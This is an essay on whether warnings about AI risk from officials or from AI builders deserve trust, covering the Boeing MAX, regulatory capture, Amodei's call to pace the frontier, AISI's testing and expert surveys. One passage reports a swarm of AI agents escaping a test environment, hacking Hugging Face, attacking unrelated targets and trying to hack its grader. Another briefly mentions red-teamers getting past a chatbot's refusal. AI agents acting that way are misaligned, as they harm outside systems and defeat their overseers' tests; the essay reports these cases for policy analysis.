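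That happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. An off-duty pilot riding in the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The next day's crew did not know about this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

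Investigators found that people inside Boeing had known about some of the dangers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a result the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and no rule required it to. In 2016 one of the authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also kept the existence of MCAS from pilots.

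The FAA had failed too. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA badly misunderstood MCAS even though both it and Boeing followed the established process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs, and its delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the same audit found the agency struggling with limited engineering resources.

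Both defenders and critics of official warnings can cite the MAX. Defenders can say it shows what can happen when a government trusts builders to judge their own work, because Boeing understood the aircraft better than anybody but was under heavy pressure to keep up with Airbus's new A320neo. Critics can point out that the FAA had legal power over the aircraft and decades of experience, yet approved a design it did not understand. They can argue that if the FAA could not follow one piece of flight software, a science ministry will struggle with a frontier AI model.

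The defenders seem to have a slightly stronger case. More engineers at the FAA might have asked better questions about MCAS, but they would still have depended on Boeing for the answers. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA specialists had judged other Boeing designs potentially unsafe, but their own managers overruled them and sided with the company. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The FAA's lack of independence from Boeing probably did at least as much damage as its lack of expertise. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Two MAX planes had crashed by then, so this is evidence of their independence more than of their foresight.

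AISI has less power than the FAA, which could have refused to certify the MAX. AISI depends heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation, and Koopman reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had declined to give it access to the company's latest model before release. An institute that relies on such cooperation can miss something as important as Boeing's simulator test, however good its staff are. The MAX case also doesn't support heeding an official who warns without any technical staff.

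### Precaution has victims too

The critics' best reply is an objection to precaution itself, and it applies whether or not the official giving the warning builds AI. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A country that gives up nuclear power, for instance, may burn more coal. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm therefore forbids the precaution as well as the thing it was meant to prevent.

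Sunstein thought people miss this because they judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, stop asking how likely an outcome is when it frightens them enough, and mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. A government that responds to public fear will tend to make the same mistakes.

If a group of AI tools would save 100,000 lives a year, a precaution that delays them by one year would lead to 100,000 deaths that the tools would have prevented. If the precaution is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves more lives than are lost to the delay only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure such a small change in that kind of risk. But officials who propose a delay and critics who oppose it are implicitly disagreeing about whether the change is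 big enough.

But Sunstein offers the objection little support. He wanted governments to compare costs and benefits with the help of technical specialists, which requires expertise but not a career in the industry. He also accepted that a government may reasonably guard against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that it considers the costs and checks that the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. AISI's directors described something close to that situation in their letter. This exception can be abused, since almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe and say that its probability is unknown, but test results like AISI's on cyber tasks help to separate serious cases from imaginary ones.

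Defenders have to concede that caution can kill people, and that an official who describes only the danger of AI has given the public half of what it needs to decide. Burnham mentioned AI's benefits, but he did not estimate how much his proposals might delay them. Some of the proposals would probably delay them very little, since a company can report an incident quickly without holding up a cure. Independent checks could cause more delay if companies had to wait for the results before releasing a model. The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, called in September for a global treaty to pause work on super-intelligent AI, and he has a much greater delay to justify.

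## What critics said when AI builders gave the warning

If officials' warnings about AI deserve little weight because officials do not build it, the same warnings should carry more weight when they come from people who do. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave such warnings, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, agreed. Some politicians took this as a reason to act, but many of the best-known opponents of AI regulation rejected the warnings, mostly by questioning the companies' motives. One of these opponents had already questioned their motives a year earlier.

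### David Sacks, Jack Clark and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, he argued that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity" and would have to face reality before anyone could tame AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

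Clark used to be a technology journalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks could have objected that Clark was not an engineer, but in this post he attacked Anthropic's motives instead. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

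A company might want a rule that costs it money for the following reason (the numbers are invented):

1. A government requires every AI company to run safety tests that cost $20 million a year, whatever the company's size.
2. A large company with $10 billion in annual sales spends 0.2% of them on the tests. A startup with $40 million in sales would have to spend half.
3. The startup closes or never opens, and its customers go to the large company.
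4. If the large company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $50 million in extra sales to recover the cost of the tests. The customers of two such startups would be more than enough.

The large company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because frightened voters and legislators are more likely to support the rule. The argument is sound only if the small company has to pay. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic had endorsed the month before Sacks's post, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example would be exempt from them. Sacks's complaint would be stronger against a law that treated all developers alike.

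### What Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for

The warnings of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

On 12 September, within days of Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build their next models. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that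 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. He used the term more loosely than the AI Security Institute and Anthropic define it. A reader who applied the institute's definition to his essay would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

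His plan had three parts:

- Embedded evaluators: outside experts such as METR get roughly the access that employees have, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors working inside them in the same way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Democratic coordination: frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
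- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify that both sides comply.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei therefore asked Washington for a waiver.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop building AI. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly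 reduce the risk.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, then asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China. She also asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes her post alongside the essay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In a more detailed post late on 13 September, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun writing safety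 cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to produce a big jump in capability. Its earlier safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models. Altman wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that he also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

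Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. News stories often list him with Amodei and Altman as having called for a slowdown or more oversight, but he made no request of his own in that post. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei.

### Hoaxes, campaigns and Trojan horses

Trump responded fairly mildly at first, telling reporters on 13 September that he would not play down the concerns and that AI would bring "more good than bad". The next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and compared the fear to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026: *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

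AI executives might ask for regulation because they sincerely think their product is dangerous. Or they might expect rules mild enough for them to survive but not their smaller rivals, as Sacks had alleged. Trump suggested neither explanation, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) treated his question as an attack on the executives' business sense. But his premise that strong rules would bankrupt Anthropic contradicts his allies' claim that the company is asking for them to get rich.

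The same day, JD Vance came closer to accusing companies of seeking regulatory capture. He acknowledged "risks to AI" but said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Sacks had left the White House by then but still advised Trump and co-chaired the president's science council (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). He suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. On the *All-In* podcast, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

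The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more detailed version of this charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He granted that Coxon was "the real thing technically", with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. But he argued that Coxon had held them long before joining the industry and had timed the resignation with help from a network of like-minded people. If so, Coxon's work at OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence of danger than it looked, because the fears came before the work. The fears could still be justified, and people who believe in a serious danger have good reason to organise a campaign about it. Greed is also a poor explanation for the resignation, since Coxon reportedly left two months before receiving company shares.

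Other critics focused on money. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and one of Sacks's co-hosts, wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the warnings self-serving. According to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026), he argued that they could help established companies fend off competitors and sell shares to the public. His point about shares fits Anthropic, which was preparing to list on the stock market, better than OpenAI, which had just shelved its plans to list in 2026. A warning might make a company's product sound powerful, but investors also pay for growth, and the prospect of a slower build-out pushed stocks down the following Monday.

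On 3 October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different complaint from Burry's, objecting to "alarmism without solutions". He agreed that people at the companies had to accept responsibility for the risks, and when an interviewer reminded him that executives were asking for regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." But Amodei had proposed remedies and had committed his company to one of them on its own. Most of the other remedies needed cooperation from a government whose president was calling the problem a hoax. Bessent's own department took some of the dangers seriously. Stan reported that Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, and that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

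Still, Bessent had found a weakness that officials who warn about AI do not share, since they do not build it. Amodei and Altman could each slow their own company down. They usually answer that a company that slows down alone just falls behind less careful ones. By the end of November they had done a little more. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that there were someone who could do something about the problem.

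The objection about China concerns the proposal itself rather than the people making it. Trump argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead, and Bessent said that Chinese models could be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. If China is only a few months behind, a slowdown of a year or two in democratic countries alone would give up the lead, unless chip restrictions delayed China by a similar amount. Amodei's claim that the United States could keep its lead under pacing therefore depends heavily on effective restrictions or on an agreement with Beijing, which Trump said in late September he did not want.

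Some politicians took the builders' warnings seriously. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for action to slow development "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Burnham told MPs in November that even the leading companies were becoming worried. Both men already had reasons to want regulation, so it is hard to know how much the builders influenced them, but both thought a builder's worry would persuade others.

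### Does the capture charge fit the proposals?

The charge that AI builders want rules that hurt their competitors does not fit Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators well. He wanted governments to impose the requirement on frontier companies, which can all afford to give a few outsiders a desk and a login. A small startup would not have to pay unless lawmakers extended the rule well beyond his proposal. Heck's testing law is more open to the charge, because its effect on small developers would depend on which models counted as "frontier". Her request to keep advanced chips from China would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, as would most policies meant to preserve the American lead.

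Coordination between the leading companies deserves more suspicion, although the danger is better described as a cartel than as capture. When every leading company agrees to slow down, each can spend less on the race without losing its place, and customers wait longer for better products. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anyone seeking a slowdown would have to promise rivals the same, since no company will agree to lose, so the phrase is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, even though a critic could quote it as a confession. It is still a good reason for a government that grants an antitrust waiver to limit the agreement to safety and check what the companies do with it. Altman's position is easier to defend here because he was prepared to start without a waiver.

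Palihapitiya's worry about open source is reasonable. Anyone can download and change an openly released model, so an evaluator inside the company that made it cannot monitor what happens to it afterwards. Rules for frontier AI might therefore end up restricting open release, which would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. But none of the three parts of Amodei's plan, as he listed them, bans open models, so the danger is in how lawmakers might extend the plan.

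A dispute in 2026 also gives some evidence about who has fought actual rules. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House, officials considered a 90-day government review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long in frontier AI and that China would race ahead. Trump then weakened the plan, which became an executive order in June. Under the simplest version of the capture argument, big AI companies should have welcomed a costly review that smaller rivals could not afford, yet leading figures in the industry opposed it. Basu does not name them, so they may have included investors and chipmakers as well as frontier developers. A 90-day wait also differs from a $20 million fee because it most hurts the companies that release new models fastest.

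Opponents of regulation have spent money as well. Sacks endorsed an operation worth more than $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. Sacks, Palihapitiya and Burry are investors. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because of his financial interest would have to dismiss most of the reassurance for the same reason.

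The charge is better used to ask which of Amodei's claims depend on trusting him. His forecast of a botnet within 6 to 12 months does, because it rests on his judgement of how fast AI is improving. His account of the Hugging Face attack depends on trusting him much less, because a competitor's models carried out the attack, a Senate investigation was under way, and he could cite an investigation by METR.

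### Critics who distrust both sides

In *Statement* (2026), published on 14 September by the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe the executives about the technology's danger. People often reason in this seemingly contradictory way because a seller who calls a product safe has an obvious reason to lie, whereas one who calls it dangerous seems to be giving something up. Critics who make the capture charge reject this inference and claim that the seller gives up nothing.

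Greer did not need the inference, because the group had campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare for years. She wanted Congress to regulate AI strictly without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies, and to listen to independent experts and the communities that AI affects most. (The statement says that the executives had called for a "pause", which Amodei had expressly not done.)

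On 17 November, two weeks before Burnham's warning to MPs, the leaders of ten British rights groups, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and JUSTICE, told him that the government kept failing to regulate AI in line with human rights. A parliamentary committee had reported on the subject two months earlier, and ministers had missed the deadline to reply. The groups pointed to systems that had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and to others that officials used without proper scrutiny in life-changing decisions about refugees. They wanted an independent regulator, binding duties on developers and users, and a ban on systems that cannot be compatible with human rights.

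Their letter raises a problem for anyone who ranks speakers by technical experience. A family wrongly refused a home by an automated system knows something about the harm that the system's designers may never learn. That knowledge matters a great deal in judging whether AI is already doing damage, though it doesn't help in judging whether AI will soon improve itself without people. Burnham's four principles deal mostly with control, disclosure and checks by outside experts, and none is specifically about discrimination.

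Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, also sided with neither camp in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which they think will determine how fast society feels the effects. They therefore want institutions to reform and society to become better at withstanding shocks. Their position does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere, since a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whoever is right about superintelligence.

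### Did the same critics change their argument?

For most of the critics, the record does not show a switch from calling officials ignorant about AI to calling AI builders greedy. Sacks complained about Anthropic's motives in October 2025 and about an organised campaign in September 2026. Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 about large companies that ask for safety rules, nineteen months before he mentioned a Trojan horse. In January 2026, Huang called the intentions of executives who asked for regulation "deeply conflicted". The best-known complaints about officials' ignorance came from Eric Schmidt and Marc Andreessen in 2023. Trump could hardly have made that complaint consistently, since he has never built an AI model and holds that the only guardrail AI needs is a clever president.

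A critic could also make both complaints without contradiction, since officials may know too little and builders may have too much at stake. But someone who insists on both has very few people left to listen to. Coxon had the technical experience and had given up a financial stake, yet Sacks and Goertzel rejected that warning, saying it came from an organised movement. Critics who want to be taken seriously on this point should say in advance whose warning they would accept. Independent evaluators such as METR are an obvious candidate, because they have technical skill and no AI products to sell.

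The episode is an imperfect test of the objection, because the builders differed from officials in wealth and motives as well as experience, and because Trump's intervention quickly made the subject partisan. According to Basu, some employees of AI companies now fear that people will hear any warning about catastrophe as an attack on the president. Still, the episode shows that technical experience was not enough to win over the leading opponents of regulation. Many of them think that the danger is small or that losing to China is worse, and the fact that a warning comes from an engineer gives them no reason to change their minds. A government that hired engineers to answer the objection might get better warnings, but it should not expect these critics to heed them.

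## Do officials lack technical knowledge, and does building make better judges?

Critics who discount official warnings rely on the claims that officials know little about AI and that people who build it are better judges of its dangers. The first claim is true of most ministers but not of the specialists some of them employ. The evidence on the second is thinner, and much of it comes from other fields. It suggests that building AI teaches people a lot about what it can do but much less about what happens once everyone else can use it.

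### Inside the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute once advertised "over 30 technical staff". By July 2026 it had more than 100, and some senior staff used to work for companies whose models they now test. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, listed in June 2026 as chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. One of the institute's job adverts, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, also mentions former Anthropic employees.

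Irving worked on language models at two of the leading companies, so it is false that nobody in the British government has built AI. But a strict critic would not count all of these people as builders. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI. Henry de Zoete, who now runs AISI, co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy tariffs and later advised Rishi Sunak on AI. Nate Burnikell, the other director, was one of many contributors to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

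The AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. It described itself in another advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, as the world's "largest and best-funded team" for understanding the risks of advanced AI. That may be true, but £66 million is very little compared with what a frontier company spends on computing.

Much of the work is trying to make models misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists in a government building in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm. People who do this kind of work learn things they would not learn from a company's description of its safeguards.

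AISI also builds software, including Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models that it released in May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and chooses how to score the results. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a log, so another team can repeat the test on a different model. METR has adopted it. Building a test is a different skill from building a model, but it is arguably closer to the skill officials need to warn about danger.

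The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A criminal with the public version would probably find a real attack harder, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the start easier.

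AISI has underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, which is the opposite of what we would expect if outsiders tended to exaggerate what AI can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the institute cut its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks almost in half between November 2025 and February 2026, and that two newer models then beat the revised trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes De Zoete as writing of the simulated network that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

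These are two underestimates in one field, and testers may publicise their surprises more than their accurate forecasts. Both were also about what models can do, and someone could underestimate a model's skill at hacking and still overestimate the harm people will do with it. But they are some evidence that officials' technical staff are not prone to exaggerate.

### Washington, Brussels and the legislatures

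The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of AISI's later annual budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it kept testing models. That September it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than leading American models and easier for attackers to hijack.

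On those figures, the United States spent much less on a specialist institute than Britain did, although it has the most legal power over frontier companies. The comparison understates American expertise, because national laboratories and intelligence agencies also employ people who work on AI. But it shows that a government with more legal power does not necessarily have more technical capacity.

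The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers than Britain's AISI but probably fewer people who can test a frontier model. The office, part of the European Commission, had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, obtain access to evaluate it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start using those powers.

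The objection fits legislators better than other officials. The US Congress had its own technology advisers until 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. A few members know the subject well. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's course in machine learning while in office. British MPs can turn to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes briefings but does not test models. When a legislator without a technical background warns about AI, the quality of the warning usually depends on the people who briefed them.

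### Pay, access and ministers

In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. An experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times the higher figure, and more if the company's shares rise. The institute therefore struggles to recruit people who want money, and does better with people who want to work on the dangers of AI. Someone who takes a large pay cut for that reason probably thought the dangers were serious before joining. The pay gap can therefore bias the institute's opinions as well as limit its staff numbers, and critics could make a stronger argument from this than from the claim that its staff are ignorant.

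Access is a bigger constraint. AISI says that it has "priority access to top models", and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But the testing that Constantin reports lasted only four days, from 10 to 13 November. A company that can refuse access, as Anthropic did that year, has the most reason to do so when a model is most worrying. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill may therefore be unable to test the models that most need testing.

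Officials do not need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. It can therefore learn from an open model roughly what closed ones could do some months earlier. This helps prepare hospitals and banks, which will face criminals using open models, but it comes too late to warn about the frontier. The institute also cautioned that the result was not a prediction of whether open models would match the latest jumps by closed models.

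Expert advice also has to reach a minister who can use it, and a government with good technical staff may still have a prime minister who lacks technical knowledge. AISI advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and in November Burnham quoted de Zoete and Burnikell to MPs the day after they wrote to him. But he studied English at university and has never worked in AI. If AISI's account of a model had differed from the company's, he could not have settled the disagreement by examining the evidence himself and would have had to decide whom to trust, as most of his listeners must.

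### Expertise without building

A person can understand a field well without being able to do the work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it competently with people who do. Engineers who train frontier models have contributory expertise, and someone who has never trained one can acquire interactional expertise by talking with those engineers for years about how they do it.

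Collins later tested this with the physics of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He had studied physicists in the field for decades but was not one himself. In an experiment published in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which of them was the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

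The experiment helps officials' case mainly by showing that testers, auditors and full-time advisers can learn enough to question builders intelligently. It does not show that ministers can pick up AI in a few briefings, because Collins is a single sociologist with decades of practice and so is not a fair sample of outsiders.

Collins and Evans also drew on a case in which officials did badly. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto hills in Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the contamination to fade within about three weeks. They based this on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the peaty soils of the hills, plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating the plants. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also ignored farmers'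 knowledge of how sheep graze.

The case supports the idea behind the objection, because people who did the work knew things that officials did not. But the farmers knew about sheep and hills, and officials would not have learned about those by building nuclear reactors. The officials also erred early on by reassuring people rather than frightening them.

Builders may now be getting less hands-on experience. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company's hiring managers have started to put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. If people gain contributory expertise by doing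 the work, employees who supervise agents will gain less of it than those who once did the same work by hand. But employees who supervise agents still see what the agents can do and how they fail, which an outsider may not.

### The certainty trough

People who build a technology can be less confident in it than people who use it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie sketched a curve of how uncertain different groups were about how well the missiles worked. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Opponents of the missiles, such as people who preferred bombers, also had doubts. Managers and military users who were committed to the missiles, and relied on figures they had not produced, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this dip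 in uncertainty the certainty trough.

Like those managers, a minister who passes on a technical warning may receive the conclusion without all the doubts of the people who reached it. Burnham, for instance, expressed less doubt about AI building AI than AISI's directors had in their letter. The managers in MacKenzie's book were confident that a machine worked, so applying his idea to warnings of danger extends it.

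The objection would also apply to people who offer reassurance about AI. Investors in AI rely on technical results that they mostly did not produce, and they have money invested in the technology. Marc Andreessen's statement that any slowdown "will cost lives" is at least as confident as anything Burnham said. Company executives may have the same problem, because a chief executive who once did research may now learn about the newest model mostly from other people's summaries.

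MacKenzie's curve is a sketch and doesn't fit every field. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the United States, reported in 2005 that some were less aware of their models' weaknesses than the curve implies. They had put years into the models and sometimes talked about them as if they were the real climate. Scientists who worked mainly with weather observations understood the models well enough to criticise them and had less at stake in them.

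If AI is similar, the best judge of a frontier model may be someone who can test it thoroughly but did not make it. The staff of AISI and METR fit that description better than a minister or the model's developers do. This is only an analogy, since nobody seems to have measured how people's certainty about a frontier model varies with how closely they work with it.

### Experts with different employers

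Toxicologists with similar training work for chemical companies, universities and governments, so comparing them can help separate the effects of technical knowledge from those of working in an industry. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed about 170 American toxicologists and about 260 members of the public. They asked how far each person agreed with statements about chemicals, such as that a small exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is likely to be harmful, or that animal studies predict effects on people.

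The public and the toxicologists differed greatly, with toxicologists thinking hard about dose while many members of the public treated any contact with a dangerous chemical as dangerous. Critics of official warnings can fairly cite this finding, because it shows how people without training can fear the wrong thing. But the toxicologists also disagreed with one another. Those in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over how well animal studies predict harm to people, a central question in their field.

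The gap between employers may exist because industrial toxicologists know more about how people really use a product, because people who think chemicals are fairly safe are more willing to work for a company that makes them, or because a salary gradually influences someone's judgement. The survey could not separate these explanations, and it had no independent measure of which group was right.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found a similar pattern in a 1993 study of views on nuclear waste among about 1,000 American scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and university scientists saw greater risks than those at private laboratories. Judging the danger requires knowledge of both how a reactor works, which physicists and engineers understand better, and what radiation does to a body, which life scientists understand better.

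### Surveys of AI researchers

Severin Field sent a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

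Industry respondents scored an average of 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The gap between industry and academics is too small to rely on, although it resembles the toxicologists' pattern. The reported industry averages are consistent with a group of 14 people, and with so few people and such varied answers, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 points. The gap between industry and safety researchers is much bigger than chance would usually produce, but there were only seven or eight safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship programme for which Field did the research. They had presumably chosen safety research because they were worried about such risks.

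Industry respondents were also the least likely to think that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.29 for academics. This gap is also small, but it does not support the idea that people who build AI see safety work as a nuisance.

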